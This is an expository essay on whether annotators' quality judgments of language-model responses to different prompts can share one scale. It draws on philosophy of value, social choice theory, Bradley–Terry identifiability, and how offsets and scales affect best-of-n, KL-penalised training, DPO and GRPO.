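# Whether human quality judgments are comparable across different prompts and contexts

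## What would it mean to compare answers to different prompts?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of what counts as a good answer from people, who either score a model's answer or pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these judgments to train new models, filter training data and rank systems. In some of these uses, developers treat the judgments as lying on one scale, so that a 4 out of 4 for advice about painkillers means the same quality as a 4 out of 4 for a birthday poem. Experiments can partly settle whether human judgments are comparable in this way. But they can only show that people compare such answers well or badly if some comparisons are correct and others are not, and it is harder than it looks to say what would make a comparison correct.

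### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt is the question or instruction a user gives a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. An annotator is a person who judges responses. Annotators act as raters when they score a single response, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and that score is an absolute rating. They make a same-prompt comparison when they choose between two responses to the same prompt, and a cross-prompt comparison when they choose between responses to different prompts. Cross-prompt comparisons are far less common, though researchers have tried them.

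Human judgment is slow and costs money, so developers train a second model to imitate it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this reward model as a function r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, the reward. Some reward models learn from absolute ratings. The more usual route runs through same-prompt comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for this kind of training. It gives the chance that an annotator who sees responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x will prefer y₁:

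P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a rater prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the rewards as latent (unobserved) quantities behind noisy choices, and training as, in effect, logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences within a prompt, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt (a prompt offset) changes no prediction.

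### Three senses of "better"

Suppose one user took ibuprofen for a sore back this morning and asks whether they can also take paracetamol. Another asks for a four-line poem for the card of a colleague who is retiring to go sailing. Each prompt gets a good response and a poor one.

The good medical response explains that most adults can take both, gives the daily limits, warns that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol and lists who should ask a pharmacist first. It is sound but rather long-winded. The poor one is just "Yes, that's fine." The good poem scans, has a joke about tides and could only be about this colleague. The poor poem rhymes "day" with "way" and never mentions the sea.

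Within each prompt the choice is easy. Across the two prompts it depends on what "better" means, and there are at least three candidates. One is fit: how well does the response answer its own prompt? Another is worth: how much good does it do the user? And there is acceptability, which is whether the response clears the bar for something of its kind. A reasonable annotator might order the four responses like this:

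| Sense of "better" | Order of the four responses |
|---|---|
| Fit | good poem, good medical response, poor medical response, poor poem |
| Worth | good medical response, poor medical response, good poem, poor poem |
| Acceptability | good medical response and both poems pass; poor medical response fails |

On fit, the good poem ranks first because a four-line card verse could hardly be better, while the medical response could be cut by half. "Yes, that's fine" ranks above the sailing poem with no sailing in it because it at least answers the question correctly. On worth, the medical response ranks above the good poem because relief from back pain matters more than a nice card, and even the bare "yes" may spare the user an uncomfortable day. On acceptability, the bottom two answers switch places. The "yes" falls below any careful standard because it gives medical advice without mentioning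 doses, whereas the weak poem harms nobody and can still go in the card.

The placings are debatable, but the three orders never contradict each other within a prompt. The good medical response is always above the poor one, and the good poem is never below the poor poem. An annotator who makes only same-prompt comparisons like these can therefore work for months without deciding which sense of "better" they mean, but they have to decide as soon as they compare answers to different prompts.

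### Good as a poem, good as medical advice

Part of the difficulty is the word "good". Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) divides adjectives into two logical kinds. "Red" is predicative, meaning that "this is a red car" splits into "this is a car" and "this is red". If I can see only that a distant object is red, and a sharp-sighted but colour-blind friend can see only that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. We couldn't learn that it is a good car by combining separate observations in this way, because "good" is attributive. In Geach's words, "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so". "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is not a big animal.

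To ask whether the medical response is better than the poem, we need a noun that says what we are comparing them as. "Poem" and "medical advice" won't work, because each describes only one of them. "Response" describes both, but it might be too general to supply a standard of goodness. Geach thought this was true of "thing" and "event", and held that it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or a bad event. "Response" is more specific, because a response is always to something, and the prompt supplies the standard. It therefore makes sense to ask how well a response fits its prompt.

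Geach also answered the objection that "good" must then be hopelessly ambiguous. No single multiplier turns every number into its square (2 must be doubled, 3 trebled), yet "square of" has one meaning and every number has a definite square. "Good response" could work in the same way, as one rule that yields a different standard for each prompt. But the squares of 2 and 3 can be compared because both are numbers. Geach's argument does not establish that goodness as medical advice and goodness as card verse are quantities of the same sort, which a cross-prompt comparison would require.

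In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that every comparison depends on a covering value, the respect in which one thing is better than another. Philosophy, for example, may be better than the game of pushpin for gaining a kind of understanding and worse for hand-eye coordination, but it is neither better nor worse without a covering value. Fit, worth and acceptability are three covering values, so two annotators who rank the poem and the medical response differently may not disagree, since they may have compared the pair in different respects.

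Naming a covering value does not guarantee an answer. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang separates several cases that people tend to confuse. Rotten eggs and the number nine are noncomparable with respect to tastiness, because a number is not the kind of thing that could be tasty. Similarly, accuracy about doses does not apply to the sailing poem. Two items are incomparable when the covering value applies to both but no positive relation, such as "better", "worse" or "equally good", holds between them. Chang also argues for a fourth relation, parity, in which two items are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

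The usual evidence for parity is a small improvement. Suppose an annotator judges that neither the good medical response nor the good poem is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, fixing one clumsy word in the poem would make it the better response, but the annotator may well still not prefer it. Real numbers cannot represent this pattern, since of any two numbers either one is larger or they are the same. A reward model that gives both responses numerical scores therefore excludes parity and incomparability. This may matter little in practice, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a tiny difference in score gives nearly even odds, which data on actual choices would rarely distinguish from parity.

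### Is helpfulness a single covering value?

A natural proposal is to compare all replies by how helpful they are. Any reply to any request can be more or less helpful, including the poem and the medical response, so noncomparability does not arise. People also seem to make such judgments without trouble. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) collected comparisons across prompts, based on which response better answered its own instruction. One prompt asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the response suggested dry skin and a good bath. Another asked for chili recipes, and the response declined, in a muddled way, for lack of cooking experience. Both responses had lost their same-prompt comparisons. When the two were compared with each other, the dog response won, on the ground that it provided an answer and the chili response did not. This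 is a judgment about how well each response fits its prompt, and it seems sound.

Chang also makes a more general argument against Joseph Raz's idea that goods of different genres, such as novels and war movies, cannot be compared. Her example uses creativity as the covering value. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter. In a row of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last, no single step could plausibly make a painter incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. By the same reasoning, the good poem is comparable with every medical response in a series of small improvements from "Yes, that's fine" to the best possible one.

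I would not rely on the middle of that row, because the argument has the same form as the old puzzle in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Its conclusion also leaves room for parity, which doesn't help anyone who wants a score. The argument does establish fairly well that an excellent response to one prompt is better than a dreadful response to another, however different the prompts are, provided that one covering value really applies to both.

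The case against helpfulness as a covering value starts from that proviso. Chang points out that most covering values have several contributory values, as philosophical talent includes originality and clarity of thought. Helpfulness in a medical response includes accuracy and caution, while in a card poem it is mostly wit and sound. If the contributory values and their weights change from prompt to prompt, "helpfulness" may name a family of standards with no fixed way to convert between them. The word can also refer to either fit or worth, and the two readings give opposite answers when we ask whether the good poem or the good medical response is more helpful.

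Helpfulness is the wrong criterion for some prompts. Bansal and colleagues note that a request for how to cook fried rice calls for a helpful response, while a request for how to steal a neighbour's wifi calls for a harmless one. An annotator comparing the two responses must first decide which quality matters more. Bansal and colleagues suggest measuring how similar two instructions are before pairing them.

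An obvious fix is to score fit from 0 to 1 on every prompt, where 0 is the worst possible answer to that prompt and 1 is the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* discusses a close parallel in welfare economics. One could treat people as equally well off when each has what they most prefer, but then a modest person content with cheap food counts as being as well off as someone whom only caviar satisfies. Similarly, this scale makes a perfect reply to a trivial question equal to a perfect reply to a very hard one, which may be right for fit but is absurd for worth.

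I think helpfulness works as a covering value for ordinary requests only when the gap in quality is wide and someone has specified whether it means fit or worth. When answers to unlike prompts are close in quality, the word "helpfulness" alone isn't enough to determine which is better.

### Levels and units

Even with a covering value, "comparable" can mean two things. The clearest account of them comes from economists, who faced the same problem when comparing people rather than prompts. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, describes how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession in the 1930s that comparing the well-being of different people had no scientific basis. From 1970 on, Sen asked which comparisons make sense instead of whether comparison is possible at all. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out the main types.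 A comparison of levels judges whether one person in one situation is better off than another person in a different situation. A comparison of units judges whether one person gains more from one change than another person gains from a different change.

For prompts rather than persons, level comparability holds when it is meaningful to say that a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Unit comparability holds when it is meaningful to say that an improvement on one prompt is larger than an improvement on another. To define "meaningful", one first decides which ways of rewriting the numbers preserve the information in them. A statement is meaningful if none of these rewritings changes whether it is true.

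Some invented rewards for the four responses show how this works:

| Response | Original reward | 5 added to the poems | All rewards squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good medical response | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Poor medical response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good poem | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Poor poem | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Adding 5 to the poems' scores is a prompt offset. The gap between good and poor stays at 2 for both prompts, but both poems now outrank both medical responses. If this column carries the same information as the original, units are comparable across prompts but levels are not. Squaring the scores keeps all four responses in order but makes the medical improvement twice the size of the poetic one (8 against 4). If squaring loses no information, only levels are comparable.

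Only units are comparable across prompts if we can replace r(x, y) with a·r(x, y) + b(x) without changing what the rewards mean, where a is positive and the same for all prompts but b(x) can differ between prompts. Only levels are comparable if we can apply any increasing function to the rewards, as long as it is the same function for all prompts. If a and b must both be the same for all prompts, levels and units are both comparable, which Sen called full comparability. If each prompt can have its own a and b, neither is comparable across prompts, although we can still compare two reward gaps within a single prompt.

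Neither kind of comparability implies the other. Two walkers can know that each has climbed 100 metres without knowing who stands higher. Conversely, Chang uses "incommensurable" only for items that share no unit of value, and observes that one of them may still be better. For example, a donation to Oxfam can be morally better than a new car although nobody can state by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, a 2025 paper on training from human feedback, sets a demanding condition for units, requiring that a gain of 5 be worth exactly five gains of 1. Ordinary five-point ratings do not meet that condition, and the paper proposes money as a measure that could.

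Judging acceptability requires a different comparison, between a response's score and zero. If zero marks the bar for each prompt, stretching each prompt's scale separately doesn't change which responses pass. This comparison can show that the limp poem passes and "Yes, that's fine" fails, but it can't rank two responses that both pass. Someone also has to decide where to set the bar for each kind of prompt.

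Comparability can be partial. In Sen's example, we can be sure that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't compare everyone's well-being exactly. Partial comparability would suit the poem and the medical response, because we can tell that a very good one is better than a very bad one of the other kind, even when we can't rank two middling ones.

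Robbins objected to comparisons between persons because nobody can see into two minds, but a single annotator can read both the poem and the medical response and weigh them against each other. This advantage disappears when different people judge the responses. In the validation part of HelpSteer, a public collection of rated responses that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use, each response had only one annotator. Comparing a 3 on one prompt with a 2 on another can therefore mean comparing two raters as well as two prompts, which is the problem Robbins raised.

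## What do same-prompt preferences leave undetermined?

One way around Robbins's problem is to have a single annotator judge everything by the same covering value. Even then, if the annotator compares only responses to the same prompt, the data will omit part of their opinion. They may be quite sure that most of the medical answers are better than most of the poems, but they are never asked to compare a medical answer with a poem.

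### Why the offset cancels

Take any reward function r and add a prompt offset c(x), which gives a second reward function r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

So r and r′ predict the same preference rate for every same-prompt comparison. They also have the same training loss, which is the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. Their pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward, is the same too, because it depends only on the sign of the difference. A developer can therefore collect more labels, reach a lower loss and score better on a same-prompt benchmark without learning anything about c(x).

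Preferences between responses to the same prompt can't distinguish two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a proposition. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, defines such reward functions as equivalent. It calls the result "a well-known under-specification issue" and proves it for the Plackett–Luce model too, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Asking annotators to rank ten responses to a prompt instead of two therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

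Absolute ratings behave differently. Suppose a developer trains the reward model by regression, so that the loss is the squared error between reward and rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this loss into two parts. For n responses to one prompt, with rewards r_j, ratings h_j and errors e_j = r_j − h_j, and with bars for averages over the prompt's responses, the mean squared error is:

(1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

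The first part measures how well the rewards reproduce the differences among the responses, and the second measures how far the average reward is from the average rating. If two responses have ratings of 2 and 4 and the model also gives them 2 and 4, both parts are zero. If 3 is added to both rewards, the first part stays at zero but the second rises to 9, so training pulls the rewards back down.

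Regression thus determines the offset, but it does so from the average rating given to that prompt's responses. If a 3 means something different for medical advice than for verse, the model's scores will have the same mismatch. A developer who trains only on the gap between two ratings drops the second part of the loss, which leaves the offset undetermined again.

### Leagues that never meet

A graph can show the same fact, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that somebody has compared. Statisticians use the same kind of graph for sports results, with teams as the dots. If the teams in a Chilean league play only each other, and the teams in a Norwegian league do the same, the season's results rank the teams within each league but don't show whether the Chilean champions would beat the worst team in the Norwegian league.

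Even a single league has one free constant, because adding the same number to every score changes no probability. Statisticians fix it by convention, either setting one team's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*). No comparison between teams depends on this choice. Two separate leagues have two free constants, and convention can fix only one of them. The other is the gap in strength between the leagues, a real difference that a convention can't settle. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, write that in such cases "no amount of data will be able to resolve the ranking" between items in different groups.

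Same-prompt preferences never compare responses to different prompts, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts has at least 10,000 unconnected groups of responses. The labels therefore leave at least 9,999 offsets between the groups' scores undetermined. There can be more, because a single prompt contributes two groups if annotators compare its four responses only in two separate pairs.

This is easy to overlook because the Bradley–Terry model works well on a related problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between answers from two language models. In Chatbot Arena, each dot is a language model. The ranking described in the paper had 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. Every vote concerns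 a single prompt, but the same models are compared on many prompts, which connects the graph. In reward modelling, each dot is one response to one prompt, and it typically appears in a single comparison.

Connected comparisons alone do not guarantee finite scores. Lester Ford Jr. proved in 1957 that finite scores exist, and are unique up to one constant, only under a further condition. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes this condition in terms of sports teams. It must be impossible to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between them. An unbeaten team violates this condition, and its score has no finite best value because raising it always improves the fit.

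In most preference data, one annotator judges each pair once, so the winner is unbeaten and the pair, taken on its own, would imply an infinite gap in scores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and says the gaps stay finite because neural networks are smooth, meaning they tend to give similar inputs similar scores. So even the gaps within a prompt depend partly on the network. To isolate the offset, the next example assumes that a hundred annotators judge each pair.

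### Two recipes and two emails

One prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe and the other for an email asking a landlord to repair a boiler. Each has two responses. Of the hundred annotators, 73 prefer the better recipe to the worse one, and 88 prefer the better email to the worse one. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, between the recipes and a gap of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, between the emails. Here are three sets of scores with those gaps:

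| Response | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse recipe | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Better recipe | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Worse email | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Better email | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Best two responses | better recipe, better email | both emails | both recipes |

All three sets fit the annotators' choices equally well, each with a training loss of 95.0 summed over the 200 choices. But a developer who wants the best two responses for further training would keep one email and one recipe under the first set, both emails under the second, and both recipes under the third.

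We could tell which set of scores is right if we knew the preference rate for a single cross-prompt comparison. Suppose annotators also compare the better email with the better recipe, and 73 per cent choose the email. The email must then score 1 more than the recipe, as it does in the first set. In the second set the email scores 6 more, so 99.75 per cent of annotators should choose it. In the third the recipe scores 4 more, so about 98 per cent should choose the recipe.

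A single vote can't determine the offset between two prompts as a known preference rate can. If one person compares the email with the recipe and picks the email, the emails have won every comparison against the recipes, so Ford's condition fails and the best-fitting offset is infinite. A lopsided pair can cause the same problem even with many voters. At a true rate of 99.75 per cent, a hundred annotators would be unanimous more than three times out of four. The most informative comparison between two prompts is therefore one between responses of roughly equal quality.

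A second bridge would test whether a single set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all the comparisons. The first set of scores implies that annotators should split evenly between the worse recipe and the worse email. If 90 per cent of them chose the email, no single set would fit. The annotators might, for instance, be judging how well each response suits its prompt in one comparison and how valuable it is in the other.

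### Equal noise and the unit

With the offset set aside, the recipe gap of 1 and the email gap of 2 look like a finding about units: the better email is twice as large an improvement as the better recipe. But this depends on an assumption about noise. Let u(x, y) be the utility that annotators are trying to judge, and let s(x) be the amount of noise in choices on prompt x. The preference rate is then:

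P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ([u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] / s(x))

A reward model that omits s(x) fits u(x, y)/s(x), up to an offset. Suppose people's tastes in soup vary widely, so s is 2 for the recipes, but people largely agree about emails to landlords, so s is ½ for the emails. Multiplying the fitted reward gaps by s gives utility gaps of 1 × 2 = 2 for the recipes and 2 × ½ = 1 for the emails. The preference rates are still 73 and 88 per cent, but the recipe is now the larger improvement.

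Noise can also differ between prompts because annotators are tired or can't follow a technical answer. If most of them can't see which of two proofs contains the error, their choices will split almost evenly, and the fitted gap will be small however serious the error is.

Sun and colleagues put a noise term in the denominator in the same way and note that it can be absorbed into the utilities. This only changes the unit of the whole scale if every prompt has the same noise, but it gives each prompt its own unit if the noise varies. In social choice theory, each prompt then has its own a and b, so neither levels nor units are comparable.

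The single cross-prompt comparison between the email and the recipe can't fix this, because it determines the offset only if we assume equal noise. More cross-prompt comparisons could help. If annotators compare both recipes with the same email, the difference between the two log-odds gives the recipe gap in units of cross-prompt noise. Comparing both emails with the same recipe gives the email gap in the same units. This still assumes that all the cross-prompt comparisons are equally noisy, but that is a narrower assumption.

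The inferred gaps also depend on the shape of the curve. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's older model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and under it preference rates of 73 and 88 per cent still imply gaps in a ratio of about 1 to 1.9. The two models differ more near the extremes. A rate of 99.75 per cent implies a gap six times the recipe gap on the logistic curve and about 4.6 times on the normal one. Even if noise were equal and the curve correct, the rate at which people choose a response might not measure how much the improvement matters.

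### One additive constant, or one per prompt?

Sun and colleagues list three assumptions a developer makes by applying the Bradley–Terry model to annotators. First, every response to every prompt has a definite utility. Second, each annotator sees that utility plus a personal bias, which depends on the annotator, the prompt and the response, and always picks the response that looks better to them. The randomness therefore comes from which annotator gets the task. Third, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, for all prompts and responses. Because that distribution has a fixed spread, the third assumption makes the noise equal across prompts and pairs of responses.

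These assumptions don't determine how responses to different prompts compare. The first assigns each response a number, but the second and third, as stated, concern two responses to the same prompt. If all three hold for the utility r, they also hold for r + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt x.

Sun and colleagues' main theoretical result can seem to contradict this. It concerns a network that reads an embedding, a list of numbers in which a language model encodes a prompt and response together. They assume that the true reward depends only on the embedding and varies smoothly with it, and that preference rates are seldom close to 0 or 1. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted preference rates converge on the true ones. Its reward differences then converge too, over most of the embedding space. They conclude that the estimated reward approaches the true one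 up to a single additive constant shared by all prompts and responses.

The discrepancy arises because the theorem bounds the average error only over pairs like those that annotators compared. Sun and colleagues let those pairs come from different prompts, and they go on to argue that such pairs make better training data. When comparisons run across all the prompts, we would expect a single undetermined constant, as in the league picture. With same-prompt data, the average never includes a cross-prompt pair. If c(x) varies smoothly with the embedding, r + c(x) is also a smooth reward function with the same preference rates within each prompt, and the theorem gives no reason to favour r. For the data that developers usually collect, the theorem therefore leaves one constant per prompt undetermined.

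The theorem also guarantees little for datasets of realistic size. Its bound shrinks as a power of the number of comparisons, and the exponent gets smaller as the embedding gets longer. For a reward with about two derivatives and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the exponent is roughly 1/500, even under the most favourable version of the assumption about extreme preference rates. Logarithmic factors aside, doubling the data would lower the bound by little more than 0.1%. Real networks may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would.

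### Can a shared network supply the offset?

One could object that a single network scores every response, using the same parameters for recipes and emails, rather than fitting each score separately. It therefore can't simply add 5 to the score of every email without changing something else. If annotators dislike evasive answers on a thousand prompts, the network may learn to subtract 3 points for evasion wherever it occurs, including on prompts it has never seen.

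The reply is correct that the network ends up with some offset, since it returns a definite number for every prompt and response. But in the simplest case, the annotators' preferences don't determine that offset. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Training on preferences is then, as Sun and colleagues note, logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The model can learn a penalty for evasion, because one response can be evasive and the other not. But a feature of the prompt alone, such as its length or whether it concerns cooking, is the same for both responses, so it subtracts to zero and its weight doesn't affect the loss. The weight stays where it started, or drifts towards zero if the training procedure penalises large weights.

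A deep network mixes prompt and response features, so training on a label for one prompt also shifts the offsets of other prompts. This shift is a side effect, and its direction depends on the architecture, the starting weights and which inputs the network represents similarly.

*Direct Preference Optimization* is a case in which one can write down exactly how the offset comes about. The method uses the language model as its own reward model. The reward of a response is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a setting that controls how far training may move the first away from the second. Because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must sum to 1, the rewards have to satisfy this condition on every prompt:

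Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1

Only one offset per prompt does so. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reference model writes only our two recipes and our two emails, each with a probability of one half for its prompt, and that β is 1. With the earlier gaps of 1 and 2, the better recipe scores 0.38 and the better email 0.57. If the reference model instead writes the better email 90 per cent of the time, that email's score drops to 0.09, well below the recipe's. The ranking across prompts reverses because the reference model's probabilities changed, even though the annotators' preferences stayed the same.

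Smoothness seems a reasonable basis for comparing very similar prompts, such as requests for lentil soup for two and for four. But Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, were unwilling to rely on it even for prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person concerned. They wanted to train a model to answer such prompts equally well, and an obvious method is to compare the average reward on each. They point out that a prompt offset would change this comparison without changing the reward model's training objective, so a gap might reflect the offset rather than the answers. (Their reward model did score the same response higher under white and male prompts.) They therefore swapped the demographic words in one set of responses and scored both sets under the same prompt, where any offset affects both equally.

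Same-prompt preferences give less basis for comparing responses to prompts as different as recipes and emails. In an appendix, Kaufmann and colleagues note that a model trained on features can support comparisons only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, they write, comparing utility across the two domains "is not grounded". Same-prompt data are even sparser, since annotators never compare poems written for different prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues' own method also infers how strong each preference is from signals such as how fast the annotator chose, but they acknowledge that it has the same limitation. A stronger preference implies a larger gap between two responses to one prompt, but adding 5 to the scores of both emails doesn't change that gap.

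## Which uses of a reward need a common scale?

Whether an arbitrary prompt offset does harm depends on how a developer uses the rewards. A simple test is to replace r(x, y) with a(x)·r(x, y) + b(x), where a(x) is positive, and see whether the developer's decision changes. The use needs a common level if changing b(x) alters the decision, and a common unit if changing a(x) does.

### Picking one answer to one prompt

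In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Adding 5 to all n rewards, doubling them, or applying any other increasing function leaves the same response on top, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. Best-of-n therefore doesn't need rewards to share a level or a unit across prompts. Neither does a data filter that keeps the best of four responses to every prompt, or a contest that counts how often one system's answer outscores another's on the same prompts.

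### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference model, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. For a single prompt, with x left out of the notation, the quantity to maximise is:

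J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

To find the best policy, define a candidate:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the reference model cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π\*. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β).

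Adding an offset c to every reward multiplies each exp(r/β), and therefore Z, by exp(c/β). The factor cancels, so the policy doesn't change. *Direct Preference Optimization* states as a lemma that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

A multiplier doesn't cancel. If the rewards for one prompt are multiplied by a, the exponent becomes a·r/β, which equals r divided by β/a. This has the same effect on the policy for that prompt as changing the penalty from β to β/a. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact for convenience when it sets the penalty to 1 and absorbs it into the reward.

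In the earlier example, the two recipes differ in reward by 1 and the two emails by 2. If β is 1 and the reference model writes each of the two responses to a prompt half the time, the trained policy writes the better recipe 73 per cent of the time and the better email 88 per cent of the time. Adding 5 to both recipes' rewards does not change the 73 per cent, but doubling the rewards instead raises it to 88 per cent.

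Noise in annotators' choices shrinks the fitted reward gaps and so keeps the policy closer to the reference. One could defend this where tastes differ, since a model should perhaps keep some variety there, but it is harder to defend where annotators couldn't follow a technical answer. A single β represents the same trade-off on every prompt only if the rewards share a unit.

### One network for all prompts

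The derivation treats each prompt separately, as if the model could reach the optimum on all of them at once. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves the recipes may make the emails worse. The developer then has to choose among the policies that the network can actually represent, by their average reward over a distribution of prompts p(x). With an offset, that average becomes:

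Σ_x p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) [r(x, y) + c(x)] = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) + Σ_x p(x) c(x)

The last term is the same for every policy because the probabilities of the responses to each prompt sum to 1. Offsets therefore cancel even when raising the reward on one prompt requires lowering it on another, provided that the policy does not affect p(x).

The scale of each prompt's rewards matters when a model is trained or judged on many prompts. Multiplying one prompt's rewards by a has the same effect as making the prompt a times as common in training and dividing its β by a. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100, while a rival is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. The first model has a much higher total, but a developer who counted every win as 1 would choose the rival, because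 it wins on two of the three prompts. The paper uses this kind of case to prove that choices alone can't always identify the best model.

Such trade-offs seem to occur in practice. The paper tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a training run with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Overfitting can also raise the loss on held-out examples, so conflicts between prompts may not explain all of these increases.

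### Baselines

An offset that doesn't change the optimum can still make it harder to reach. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this kind of training, samples responses and adjusts their probabilities according to their scores. Suppose the policy writes each recipe half the time, and a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of the better one. The basic estimate of the gradient from one sampled response is its reward times the derivative of its log-probability, which is +½ for the better recipe and −½ for the worse one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the estimate is either ½ or 0, and averages ¼. With rewards of 101 and 100, it is either 50.5 or −50. The average is still ¼, but detecting it would take far more samples.

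The remedy is to subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.5 in the first case and 100.5 in the second, every sample gives exactly ¼. PPO usually trains a second network to predict future reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that some earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt. A poor baseline slows training, but it doesn't favour one prompt over another in the objective.

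### Dividing by the spread

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO, 2024) needs no second network. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting μ removes the prompt's level b(x), and dividing by σ removes its unit a(x). GRPO therefore gives the same advantages whether or not rewards share a level or unit across prompts.

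This still imposes a choice of unit, which for every prompt is now one standard deviation of reward among the policy's own current responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, only the sign of the difference remains. The recipes' gap of 1 and the emails' gap of 2 both become advantages of +1 and −1. So would a gap of 100 for correcting the medical error and a gap of 0.2 for better wording.

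The effect is easiest to calculate when a checker marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), as in training on mathematics. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, let p be the chance that the policy solves a problem. Without the division, training maximises the average of p. With it, and with large groups, training maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a result they credit to earlier work. The weight on a small gain in p is the slope of this function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 per cent of the time. A rise from 5 to 6 per cent therefore counts for more than twice as much as one from 50 to 51.

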